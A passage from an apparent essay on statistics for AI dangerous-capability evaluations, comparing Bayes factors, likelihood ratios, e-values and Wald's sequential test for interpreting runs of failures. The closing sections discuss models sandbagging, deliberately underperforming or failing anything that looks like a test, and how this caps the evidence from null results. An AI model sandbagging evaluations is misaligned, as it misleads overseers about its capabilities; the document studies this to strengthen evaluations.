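and the same formula with w₀ gives the probability under the reassuring hypothesis. The Bayes factor is the first probability divided by the second. Harold Jeffreys developed the method in the 1930s, and Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery's review of 1995 became a standard reference on it.

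Suppose that the model fails all 30 attempts and the hypotheses are "10% or more" and "below 10%". Each success rate p gives this result a probability of (1 − p)³⁰. If all the rates between a and b have equal weight, the average of these probabilities is

[(1 − a)³¹ − (1 − b)³¹]/[31 × (b − a)].

- For rates below 10%, the average is (1 − 0.9³¹)/3.1 = 0.310.
- For rates from 10% to 100%, it is 0.9³¹/27.9 = 0.00137. The ratio is 0.310/0.00137, or about 227 to 1 for the low range.
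- For rates from 10% to 30%, it is (0.9³¹ − 0.7³¹)/6.2 = 0.00615. The ratio is then about 50 to 1 for the low range.

The two ratios differ because equal weighting up to 100% puts more than three-quarters of the worrying hypothesis's weight on rates above 30%. At those rates, a model would fail 30 times in a row less than once in 44,000 evaluations. The wide weighting therefore gives the null result a very low probability, which makes the low range look better by comparison. An evaluator who expects a dangerous model to succeed only occasionally should use the narrower range or a similar one.

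Another option is to compare only the best-fitting rate in each range. Below 10%, the best fit to 30 failures is 0%, which gives them a probability of 1. From 10% upwards, the best fit is 10%, which gives them a probability of 0.042. The ratio is 1/0.042, or about 24 to 1. The same three methods give these results for the other outcomes in the example:

| Successes in 30 attempts | All rates weighted equally | Worrying rates confined to 10–30% | Best-fitting rate in each range |
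|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0044 (227 to 1 for the low range) | 0.020 (50 to 1 for the low range) | 0.042 (24 to 1 for the low range) |
| 1 | 0.023 (44 to 1) | 0.10 (9.8 to 1) | 0.38 (2.6 to 1) |
| 3 | 0.18 (5.4 to 1) | 0.82 (1.2 to 1) | 1 (even) |

Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, gives a verbal scale for such ratios. On that scale, the evidence from 30 failures is "strong" at 24 to 1, "very strong" at 50 to 1 and "overwhelming" at 227 to 1.

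In the bottom row, three successes favour the low range by 5.4 to 1 under equal weighting. This is consistent with the earlier result, where three successes and a uniform prior left a 62% probability that the success rate was above 10%. A uniform prior over all success rates sets the probability of each hypothesis as well as the weighting within it, and it gives a 90% prior probability to rates above 10%. The three successes lowered that to 62%, so they counted against the worrying range. Similarly, 30 failures leave a 3.8% probability of the worrying range for someone who starts at 90%, but only 0.4% for someone who starts at 50% and uses the same weightings.

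Equal weighting isn't neutral either, because, as Chugg and colleagues note, a weighting that is uniform on one scale need not be uniform on another. An evaluator might weight success rates equally on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. With 0.1% as the lowest rate considered, the ratio after 30 failures is then about 147 to 1 instead of 227 to 1.

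### Comparing the best-fitting rates

The best-fit method has a theory behind it, known as the generalised law of likelihood. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, derives it from two axioms:

1. If every rate in range A makes the data more probable than any rate in range B does, the data support A over B.
2. If the data support a claim over B, they also support anything that the claim implies over B.

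Suppose the best-fitting rate in A makes the data more probable than any rate in B does. By the first axiom, the data support that rate over B. If that rate is the true one, the true rate is in A, so by the second axiom the data support A over B. The axioms establish only which range the data support, not how strongly. Zhang measures the strength of the support by the ratio of the best fits because that seems natural, and says the choice doesn't follow from the axioms.

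Zhang applies the method to the trial in which Royall declined to compare "above 20%" with "20% or less". With 9 successes in 17 patients, the best-fitting rate above 20% is 53%, and the data favour "above 20%" by 91 to 1. Medical researchers need such comparisons. In another of Zhang's examples, a trial with 164 children tested whether chemotherapy's response rate was at most 10 percentage points lower than radiation therapy's. The ratio was 138 to 1 in favour of this claim, but only 1.4 to 1 in favour of the claim that chemotherapy was better. Claims about AI models often have the same form, for instance that access to a model raises novices' success rate by no more than some margin.

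Bayesians can reject the second axiom. Two successes in 30 attempts favour a success rate of exactly 10% over 1% by 6.9 to 1. "Exactly 10%" implies "10% or more", so by the axiom the data should also support "10% or more" over 1%. But if all rates from 10% to 100% have equal prior weight, the Bayes factor favours 1% by 2.4 to 1, because most of those rates predict far more than two successes. A Bayesian would find this reasonable, since a vague claim deserves less credit than a precise claim that fits the result. Zhang would reply that it makes no sense for the data to support "exactly 10%" over 1% but count against "10% or more".

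The two sides are judging different things. The best-fit ratio measures how well each range can account for the data when its best rate is chosen afterwards, while the Bayes factor measures how well each range predicted the data, given some view of which rates were plausible. Bickel proves that the best-fit ratio is itself a Bayes factor, with all the weight in each range on the rate that turned out to fit best. He also proves that no other measure both equals a change in odds under some weighting and never gives a claim more support than it gives anything that claim implies. But nobody could have stated this weighting before the test. After 30 failures, it amounts to assuming that a reassuring model never succeeds and that a worrying one succeeds exactly 10% of the time.

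Best-fit ratios also can't be multiplied across sets of data, which Chalom and Prado consider the most serious objection. Suppose that a model fails its first 15 attempts and then succeeds in 3 of the next 15. The first batch favours the low range by 4.9 to 1 and the second favours the high range by 1.9 to 1, so multiplying them gives about 2.5 to 1 for the low range. But the 30 attempts analysed together favour neither range. The multiplication goes wrong because the best-fit rate within each range can differ between batches. In the low range (below 10%), it is 0% for the first batch and just under 10% for the second. Bayes factors avoid this if the evaluator updates the weighting after each batch.

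### When a weighting is spread too widely

The best-fit ratio can never favour the claim that a model cannot do a task at all over the claim that it sometimes can. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, a success rate of 0% fits perfectly, but rates just above 0% fit almost as well, so the ratio is 1. A Bayes factor can strongly favour 0%. If the alternative gives equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100%, the 30 failures favour 0% by 31 to 1. In general, n failures favour it by n + 1 to 1. If the alternative gives equal weight only to rates up to 1%, the 30 failures favour 0% by just 1.2 to 1. Nearly all of the 31 to 1 support therefore comes from assuming that a model able to do the task would do it often.

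With more data, the same effect produces the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a frequentist test can reject a point hypothesis that a Bayes factor strongly favours. Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 prompts, get 120 harmful answers, and want to know whether the underlying rate is above 1%. The p-value against "1% or less" is 0.028, so a test at the 5% level rejects it. But if the alternative gives equal weight to every rate from 1% to 100%, the Bayes factor favours exactly 1% by more than 50 to 1.

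The data are plausible only under rates close to the observed 1.2%, roughly from 1% to 1.4%. A weighting that runs from 1% to 100% puts about 0.4% of its weight in that range and the rest on rates that would have produced hundreds or thousands of harmful answers. A rate of exactly 1% doesn't fit very well, but it fits far better than the average rate in the alternative. With more prompts, the range of plausible rates narrows, so the wide weighting puts even less of its weight there. If the number of prompts quadruples and the p-value stays the same, the ratio in favour of 1% roughly doubles.

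The conflict in this example disappears if the alternative covers only rates from 1% to 2%. The Bayes factor then favours the alternative over a rate of exactly 1% by about 1.8 to 1, and the best-fit ratio favours a higher rate by 6.7 to 1. The paradox is a reason to distrust a wide weighting presented as neutral or cautious, but not to reject Bayes factors altogether. An evaluator who extends the worrying range to 100% to avoid overlooking any danger makes a null result look more reassuring, as happened when the wider range raised the ratio from 50 to 227.

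### What an evaluator can report

Each way of reporting the 30 failures leaves a different judgment to the reader or the evaluator:

| Report | Result after 30 failures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two named rates | 17 to 1 for 1% over 10% | Leaves out every other rate |
| The whole likelihood curve | (1 − p)³⁰ | Readers must supply their own weighting |
| Two ranges with a gap between them | At least 17 to 1 for "1% or less" over "10% or more" | Leaves out rates between 1% and 10% |
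| Best-fit ratio | 24 to 1 for "below 10%" | Uses rates picked after the test |
| Bayes factor with a declared weighting | 50 to 1 or 227 to 1 for "below 10%" | Depends on the weighting |
| A range of Bayes factors | 26 to 1 up to 227 to 1 for "below 10%" | Depends on which weightings the evaluator includes |

An evaluator can avoid a prior by comparing two named success rates, but must still judge which rates to compare. The same 30 failures favour 1% over 5% by only 3.4 to 1, but 1% over 20% by about 600 to 1. An evaluator who names 10% as the worrying rate has in effect put all the weight on 10%, and that choice needs as much justification as any other weighting.

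The whole curve requires no such choice and takes almost no effort to publish. If the attempts are independent and have the same success rate, anyone who knows k and n can draw it. The Bayesian statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalom and Prado quote, recommended graphing the likelihood function because people start from different priors. The statistician Jeffrey Blume has argued that the graph is enough. Zhang disagrees, because people running clinical trials have to decide whether the evidence supports a specific claim, and by how much. A regulator with a threshold has to decide this too, but an evaluator can publish both the curve and a ratio.

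Null results can be used to compare two ranges of success rates without choosing how to weight the rates within them. Thirty failures become less probable as the success rate rises, so the worst fit among rates of 1% or less is 1%, and the best fit among rates of 10% or more is 10%. Whatever the weighting, the ratio in favour of the lower range is therefore at least (0.99/0.90)³⁰, or 17 to 1. Royall himself accepted that data support one range over another if every rate in the first has a higher likelihood than every rate in the second. However, this comparison ignores the rates between the two ranges, and the guaranteed minimum ratio falls as the gap narrows. For "5% or less" against "10% or more", it is 5 to 1.

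This guarantee is less useful once there are successes. The range "10% or more" includes rates close to 100%, at which only 3 successes in 30 attempts would be almost impossible, so weightings concentrated on those rates favour "1% or less". If the evaluator can justify an upper limit of 30% on the worrying rates, 3 successes in 30 favour "10% to 30%" over "1% or less" by at least 2.3 to 1, whatever the weighting.

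If there is no gap, an evaluator can report how much the Bayes factor varies over a set of reasonable weightings. In the table, all rates within each range have equal weight, and the upper limit of the worrying range varies from 20% to 100%. A sceptic might want to include more extreme weightings. The least reassuring one puts all of the worrying range's weight on exactly 10%, and under it the 30 failures favour the low range by only 7.3 to 1. A developer who reports only 227 to 1 has chosen the most favourable Bayes factor in the table.

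Averaging also weakens the protection against misleading evidence. For two point hypotheses, misleading evidence of strength 8 has a probability of at most 12.5%. With a Bayes factor, this limit holds on average over the declared weighting, but not for every rate in the range. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% has two successes or fewer in 41% of evaluations, and with equal weighting each of those results favours "below 10%" by at least 14 to 1. With the best-fit ratio, only a null result favours the low range by 8 to 1 or more, and this model produces one in 4.2% of evaluations. E-values guarantee a limit for every rate in the tested hypothesis, which matters most when evaluators decide during testing when to stop.

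For a small test, it seems best to publish k and n, the guaranteed ratio for two ranges separated by a gap, and a range of Bayes factors under weightings the evaluator chose before the test. The best-fit ratio is also useful because it limits the damage from an overly wide weighting, but it is a poor choice as the only figure because evaluators can't combine it with later results.

### The precedent in forensic science

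Forensic scientists already divide the work as likelihoodists recommend. An expert reports how much more probable a finding is on the prosecution's account than on the defence's, and the court combines this likelihood ratio with its own view of the other evidence. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this approach in its 2015 guideline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unrelated people would also match. If the true source would certainly match, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1. A prosecutor who concluded that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source would be ignoring the prior, as people often do with medical tests. The opposite mistake is to call the match worthless because about 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match. Even if all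 10,000 were suspects, the match would make the defendant about 20 times as likely to be the source as before.

The definition of the hypotheses also affects what belongs in the ratio, as the British case of Sally Clark illustrates. Two of her sons died in infancy, and a paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had assumed that the deaths were independent, although a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely. A court convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. If the rival hypotheses are that she killed both boys and that both died naturally, their deaths are equally probable under each, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The rarity of two natural deaths belongs in the prior odds, where the court has to compare it with the rarity of a mother killing two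 of her children.

In 2017, Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objected to expert witnesses giving courts a likelihood ratio. They argued that Bayes' rule requires jurors to use their own likelihood ratio, and that an expert's ratio is personal too because it depends on the expert's choice of data and statistical model. They wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. Franco Taroni, Alex Biedermann and other forensic statisticians have defended the practice. They agree that the ratio expresses a judgment, but say that every probability does, and that an expert can still help a court by giving a figure and explaining the reasons for it. They also oppose giving a range, because they think the expert should average any uncertainty into a single number.

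In AI evaluations, Lund and Iyer's objection is weak against a ratio between two named success rates. Everyone who accepts the binomial model will calculate the same 17 to 1 ratio in favor of a 1% success rate over a 10% one after 30 failures. The objection is much stronger against a ratio between ranges of success rates, where reasonable people can get 50 or 227 from the same 30 failures. A regulator given a single averaged number would not see that difference, so Lund and Iyer's proposal seems better here than Taroni and Biedermann's.

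The evaluator knows how the test worked and what results to expect at each success rate, while the regulator may know about other evidence and is responsible for the decision. Like a forensic expert, the evaluator can contribute this expertise by reporting a likelihood ratio, without also deciding how probable it was that the model was dangerous.

The forensic analogy fails because the evaluator lacks data for the weighting. "Someone else left the blood" is also a composite hypothesis, since it covers both strangers and the suspect's brothers, who have very different chances of matching. But forensic scientists can estimate those chances from population databases and family relationships. Evaluators have no comparable database of how often dangerous models succeed at a new task. Models can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, a problem with no equivalent in matching bloodstains.

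The two cases also differ in who defines the hypotheses. Whether the defendant left the blood is a question about a past event, but the regulator chooses the success rate that separates worrying models from reassuring ones. If the regulator lowers that rate from 10% to 5%, the ratio from 30 failures drops from 227 to 1 to about 74 to 1, with all rates weighted equally. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a ratio for "capable" until someone has set the rate.

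Evaluators can usually run more attempts, an advantage over forensic scientists, who often can't collect more blood from a crime scene. If all success rates below 10% have equal weight, 30 straight failures favour that range over higher rates by at least 7.3 to 1, however the higher rates are weighted. After 100 straight failures, the minimum is about 3,700 to 1.

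## Does it matter when testing stopped or how many tests were run?

Evaluators who can run more attempts have to decide when to stop, and they may decide after looking at the results. Suppose a model fails 44 times and succeeds on attempt 45, and testing ends there. The evaluators may have planned exactly 45 attempts, or they may have planned to stop at the first success. The model's record is the same either way, but the p-value against a success rate of 10% or more is 0.052 under the first plan and 0.0097 under the second.

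The two p-values differ because they include different results that did not occur. With 45 planned attempts, the results that fit a 10% rate at least as badly as the observed result are no successes and one success on any attempt, which together have a probability of 0.9⁴⁵ + 45 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.052. If testing was to stop at the first success, the results that fit at least as badly are those in which the first 44 attempts fail, which have a probability of 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.0097. The 95% upper bound on the success rate also falls from 10.1% to 6.6%.

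If the evaluators planned 45 attempts, the likelihood is 45 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁴. If they planned to stop at the first success, it is p × (1 − p)⁴⁴. The 45 cancels in any ratio, so the likelihood ratio for 10% against 1% is 0.15 under both plans, or 6.6 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Under the likelihood principle, two results provide the same evidence about p if their likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor. Likelihoodists accept this principle. Most Bayesians do too, because a constant factor drops out of Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean here is 4.3% under either plan.

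Chugg and colleagues point out that Bayesians who choose priors by a formal rule can violate the likelihood principle, because the rule may depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys's rule, for example, gives a posterior mean of 3.3% if the plan was to make 45 attempts and 2.2% if it was to stop at the first success.

### The argument over stopping

Likelihoodists find it absurd that evidence about a model should depend on what its evaluators would have done if the results had been different. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a trial of 50 patients. The researchers tell their boss that the result is promising but not conclusive, and he offers to pay for 30 more patients. Then he hears that the p-value is 0.1 and withdraws the offer. The trial ends with the planned 50 patients, but the p-value is no longer valid, because other results would have led to a longer trial.

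Frequentists reply that anyone who ignores the stopping rule can easily be misled. The three plans for clearing a model each had an error rate just under 5%: no successes in 30 attempts, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. But if a developer whose model fails to qualify after 30 attempts can continue to 46, and then to 61, a model with a 10% success rate will be cleared 8.7% of the time. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* gives figures for a researcher who tests normally distributed data for significance at the 5% level after every observation. If there is no real effect, the researcher will have found a "significant" one by the tenth observation 19% of the time and by the hundredth 37.5% of the time, and is certain to find one eventually.

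Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, accept this arithmetic but blame the frequentist measure. The Bayesian Leonard Savage had argued the same at a forum in 1959. Peter Armitage, an expert on medical trials, answered that someone who doesn't know about such a stopping rule will be misled, and asked whether Bayesian methods didn't have the same problem. Savage replied that with two point hypotheses, the chance of ever getting a likelihood ratio of r or more in favour of the false one is at most 1/r. Mayo objects that Armitage's example instead involved a range of alternatives and a uniform prior.

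Mayo is right that the answer is different when the hypothesis covers a range of success rates. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior keeps testing until the posterior probability of "10% or more" drops below 5%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, this will eventually happen, and the evaluator will wrongly clear the model. A Bayesian can answer that such cases are rare if models' success rates follow the prior, and that at most 5% of the models cleared this way will then have rates of 10% or more. That is a good answer for someone who trusts the prior, but a regulator who doesn't will want a limit on the chance of clearing a model whose true rate is exactly 10%.

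### Birnbaum's proof

In 1962, Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that many frequentists accept. The sufficiency principle allows people to discard details that don't bear on p, such as the order of successes in a fixed number of attempts. Under the conditionality principle, when an experiment is chosen at random, such as by a coin toss, the evidence depends only on the experiment that was run. Gandenberger's *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* gives the example of a scientist who wins a coin toss for the laboratory's more precise thermometer. It would be strange if she had to treat her reading as less reliable because she might have lost the toss.

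Applied to the 45 attempts, the proof runs as follows:

1. Imagine that evaluators toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they make 45 attempts, and if it lands tails, they continue until the first success.
2. The probability of heads followed by one success in 45 is ½ × 45 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁴. The probability of tails followed by a first success on attempt 45 is ½ × p × (1 − p)⁴⁴. Given that one of these happened, the probability that the coin landed heads is 45/46, whatever p is. Learning how it landed therefore reveals nothing about p, and by sufficiency both results carry the same evidence.
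3. By conditionality, each result carries the same evidence as it would have if the evaluators had chosen that plan without tossing a coin.
4. One success in 45 planned attempts is therefore equivalent to a first success on attempt 45, even though nobody tossed a coin.

Mayo (2014) argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that a frequentist cannot carry out steps 2 and 3 together. In her view, assessing the evidence requires the probabilities of other possible results. In step 2 these come from both plans, so the p-value is the average of 0.052 and 0.0097, or 0.031. In step 3 they come only from the plan that the evaluators followed, so the p-values are again 0.052 and 0.0097. She concludes that someone can accept both of Birnbaum's principles and still reject the likelihood principle.

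Gandenberger replies that Birnbaum's principles are only about which results are equivalent as evidence, not about how to calculate anything. The conflict Mayo describes arises only for someone who already measures evidence by the probabilities of unobserved results, the practice in dispute. Statisticians who commented on her paper were also divided. Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, did not think she had clarified the matter, while another *Discussion* with the same title accepted her reasoning. Gandenberger seems right about the logic. To avoid the conclusion, a frequentist has to reject one of the equivalences, and both are hard to reject.

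James Durbin and John Kalbfleisch had tried to block the proof by restricting when its principles apply. Gandenberger's proof avoids their restrictions by replacing sufficiency with the idea that it makes no difference whether a result comes from one random step or from two steps with the same overall probabilities. For example, suppose two regions of a spinner are known to fill half of it. Spinning it once tells us as much about the regions' sizes as tossing a coin to select a half and then spinning within that half. Gandenberger constructs an artificial experiment that can be split into two steps in two ways. He uses it to show that any result is equivalent to a "yes" from a simple yes-or-no experiment, and that this experiment is the same for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

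He warns against using either proof to dismiss frequentist methods. The proofs imply that p-values don't measure evidence, but someone might have other reasons to use them, such as controlling errors, which Birnbaum himself cared about.

### Wald's two boundaries

Evaluators can look at the results after every attempt and still control their errors if they plan for it. Abraham Wald published the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It uses the same likelihood ratio as before:

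1. Choose two success rates, such as 10% and 1%. Set a limit α on the chance of a false alarm about a model at 1%, and a limit β on the chance of clearing a model at 10%.
2. After each attempt, update the likelihood ratio.
3. Raise the alarm if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, clear the model if it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise make another attempt.

With both limits at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The test clears the model if its first 31 attempts all fail, and each success adds 24 or 25 to the number of failures required. It flags the model if there are two successes in the first 19 attempts or three in the first 44. The model that first succeeded on attempt 45 would have been cleared after attempt 31.

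This test clears a model at 10% about 5.0% of the time and raises a false alarm about a model at 1% about 2.3% of the time. The fixed plan of 61 attempts has almost the same error rates, but the sequential test takes only about 40 attempts on average at 1% and 24 at 10%. The reduction at 1% is close to the 40% maximum that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found for their sequential test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates takes fewer attempts on average at either rate. For a model at 4%, between those rates, the test takes about 50 attempts on average and its verdict is little better than chance.

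The boundary formulas are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. Boundaries of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that both error rates are at most 5%.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

A likelihood ratio against a point hypothesis keeps such a guarantee even if the evaluators have no stopping rule. To see why, suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that p is 1%, using an approach that the statistician Glenn Shafer developed in 2021. Each success multiplies the bettor's money by 10 and each failure by 0.909, so the money always equals the likelihood ratio for 10% against 1%. If p is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the bet is fair.

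An e-value is the payoff of any bet that is fair or unfavorable to the bettor if the tested hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running series of bets that has this property whenever the bettor stops. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang showed how to convert p-values into e-values, usually with some loss of sensitivity. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen developed e-values for what they call safe testing, which lets researchers decide to collect more data after seeing a promising result.

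The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. In the form given in Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. This holds because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to leave. If a bettor starts with $1 and plans to leave on reaching $20, the chance of getting there times $20 cannot exceed $1, so the chance is at most 5%. Ville's limit applies to all looks at the data together, while Royall's limit on misleading evidence, in the form proved earlier, applies only to a single look. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states that when deployed models are monitored, the limit on false alarms holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops.

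To clear a model, evaluators have to bet against the composite hypothesis "10% or more". One way is to bet on a rate of 1%, so that each failure multiplies the money by 1.1 and each success by 0.1. At a success rate of p, the expected multiplier is 1.1 − p, which is at most 1 for every p from 10% upwards. The guarantee therefore covers the whole worrying range without any weighting of the rates within it. But evaluators still have to choose which reassuring rate to bet on, or how to spread their money over several:

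| Bet against "10% or more" | Failures in a row needed to reach 20 | E-value after 44 failures and a success |
|---|---|---|
| All on 0% | 29 | 0 |
| All on 1% | 32 | 6.6 |
| All on 5% | 56 | 5.4 |
| Spread equally over 0–10% | 43 | 4.7 |

Whichever bet evaluators choose and however often they check, a model with a success rate of 10% or more will reach 20 in at most 5% of evaluations. The weighting affects how quickly evidence builds up, but a poor choice cannot raise the error rate above 5%. Evaluators can also adjust their bet as they learn, as long as each bet depends only on earlier attempts. A Bayes factor between two ranges does not guarantee this 5% limit. For harder problems, Chugg and colleagues describe universal inference, which divides the likelihood under a declared weighting by the likelihood of the best-fitting rate in the tested range.

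With a bet on a 1% success rate, the e-value would have passed 20 after 32 failures, and the tester could have cleared the model then. The success on attempt 45 lowers the e-value to 6.6. The error guarantee covers a decision made at attempt 32, but anyone asking what all 45 attempts show should use 6.6.

E-values also have drawbacks. A test with a planned number of runs needs 29 straight failures to reject a success rate of 10% or more, while an e-value that bets on a 1% rate needs 32. Chugg and colleagues also concede that two analysts can get different e-values from the same data, and that a low e-value need not support the hypothesis being tested, because the analyst may have bet badly.

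### Sequential testing of AI systems

Cost is one reason to stop tests of AI models early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on Bayesian stopping rules, calculates that running 200 tasks, each with 1,000 items, five times takes a million model calls. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts Wald's test and related methods to comparing and ranking models. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to programs that check the work of AI agents. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that the savings depend on how difficult the comparison is, since telling two similar models apart may take almost the whole benchmark.

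Some stopping rules can miss rare dangers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests repeating each prompt until the estimated failure rate stabilizes, typically after 20 to 50 samples. But the estimate also looks stable when it stays at zero because no failure has appeared yet. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving 50 harmless answers in a row.

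*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values for audits in which the auditor chooses each test case after seeing the earlier results. The audits test the claim that a system is accurate enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. In one experiment, an AI system that extracted social information from clinical notes agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and exposed the problem with fewer cases than audits planned in advance required. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases.

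Audits planned in advance often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues stress that a pass shows only that this auditor found no weakness, unless the auditor is good enough to find any weakness eventually. They also prove that no always-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set beforehand. Similarly, evaluators looking for a prompt that brings out a hidden capability can stop early if they find one, but a failure is informative only after a long and competent search.

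### Reporting the best of several attempts at elicitation

Suppose evaluators try ten prompts, with 30 attempts for each. The best prompt gives two successes, another gives one and the other eight give none. Taken alone, the best prompt's result has a p-value of 0.036 against the hypothesis that its success rate is 1% or less. But if every prompt has a success rate of 1%, there is a 31% chance that at least one of the ten will give two or more successes. A frequentist can correct for the search by multiplying the p-value by ten (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.36.

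A likelihoodist would still report 6.9 to 1 in favour of 10% over 1% for the best prompt, because the results of the other nine don't change the likelihood for that one. The evaluators probably have a broader question in mind. Suppose the worrying hypothesis is that one of the ten prompts, each equally likely to be the one, has a success rate of 10% and the rest have 1%. The likelihood ratio for this hypothesis against "1% for all ten" is the average of the ten separate ratios, (6.9 + 0.63 + 8 × 0.057)/10 = 0.80, which slightly favours 1% for all ten. A Bayesian who gives the ten prompts equal weight gets the same number. It is also a valid e-value, because any average of e-values is an e-value, even if the tests depend on one another.

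Evaluators should still search for the best prompts and tools, because an attacker would. They can avoid overstating a prompt's success rate by choosing the prompt with one set of attempts and measuring the rate with new ones. That rate needs no correction for the number of prompts tried, because the evaluators chose the prompt before making the new attempts.

Hiding results is more serious. Suppose a developer runs up to three separate evaluations of 30 attempts each and publishes only one with no successes. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would produce at least one such null result 12% of the time, and a model that succeeds on 1% would do so 98% of the time. For a reader who knows about this practice, the published result therefore favours 1% over 10% by about 8 to 1, not 17 to 1. The likelihood principle doesn't excuse the practice, because it makes the stopping rule irrelevant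 only to someone who has all the data. A Bayesian or likelihoodist who sees only selected results must include the selection in the likelihood.

### Testing many capabilities at once

Evaluators often test a model for many dangerous capabilities, which makes at least one false alarm more likely. If they run 30 attempts at each of 20 independent tasks and raise an alarm at two successes, a model with a 1% success rate on every task will set off at least one alarm 52% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers the maximum false-alarm rate for each task from 5% to 0.25%, so an alarm requires four successes instead of two. But the chance of detecting a 10% success rate on a given task then drops from 82% to 35%. This is a bad tradeoff for a safety test, and critics of OpenAI's 2024 trial on biological threats made a similar complaint about the correction used there.

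If evaluators instead assume the model is dangerous and require it to pass every test, they don't need to correct for the number of tests to protect the public. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the model passes each test by failing all 30 attempts at the task. A model with a success rate of at least 10% on even one task has at most a 4.2% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 4.2% chance of passing all 20. The risk falls on the developer instead, because a model with a 1% success rate on every task would pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 evaluations. If evaluators made 61 attempts per task and allowed up to two successes, that model would pass all 20 tests 62% of the time.

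Likelihoodists would report 20 separate ratios without correcting for the number of tests, although the chance that at least one ratio is misleading grows with that number. For the model at 1%, at least one task will favour 10% over 1% by a factor of 8 or more in about 6% of evaluations. Bayesians don't correct the ratios either, but they combine each with a prior, and a hierarchical model such as HiBayES pulls an isolated high score towards the scores on the other tasks. This adjustment is sensible if the tasks draw on similar skills, but it can hide a capability that really is different from the rest.

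## When a failure or a success may not be genuine

All three schools need to know how probable the results would be if the model had the capability. A frequentist uses this probability to find the error rate of a rule, a likelihoodist puts it into the ratio, and a Bayesian uses it to update a prior. If a model has a 10% success rate, the probability that it fails all 30 attempts is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. That figure assumes that the model was trying and that the evaluators' prompts and tools let it perform at its best. If the model might have been sandbagging, or the elicitation might have failed, the probability of 30 failures is higher, and it is often the least certain number in the calculation.

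### Why more failures may not help

Suppose that a capable model fails every attempt with probability s, for whatever reason, and otherwise performs at its usual success rate p. The probability of n failures is then

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that cannot do the task is certain to fail, so the ratio in favour of "cannot do it" is 1 divided by this expression. The expression is at least s however large n is, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/s.

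If s is zero, 30 failures favour "cannot do it" over a 10% success rate by about 24 to 1. If s is 10%, the probability that the capable model fails all 30 times rises from 4.2% to 13.8%, and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1.

| Probability s that a capable model fails every attempt | Ratio for "cannot do it" after 30 failures | After 100 failures | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 to 1 | about 38,000 to 1 | none |
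| 1% | 19 to 1 | just under 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 7 to 1 | just under 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | just under 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The limit exists because a single cause spoils every attempt. A missing software tool, or a policy of failing anything that looks like a test, affects all the attempts together, so repeating them doesn't raise the limit. There would be no limit if the model instead threw away one attempt in ten at random. Its success rate would drop from 10% to 9%, thirty failures would still favour "cannot do it" by 17 to 1, and further failures would keep raising the ratio. Adding a different method of elicitation might raise the limit. If two methods each missed a capable model 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would miss it only 1% of the time, and the limit would rise to 100 to 1. However, a model that was deliberately failing would probably do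 so under both methods.

The other schools face the same limit. With s at 10%, a regulator who clears models after 30 failures will clear 13.8% of those with a 10% success rate, compared with 4.2% if s were zero, and no number of attempts will bring this below 10%. If s is above 5%, the 95% upper bound after a null result is 100%, because unbroken failure has a probability above 5% at every success rate, so none can be rejected. A Bayesian who starts out 90% sure that the rate is 10%, with "cannot do it" as the only alternative, will always remain at least 47% sure if s is 10%, however many failures follow.

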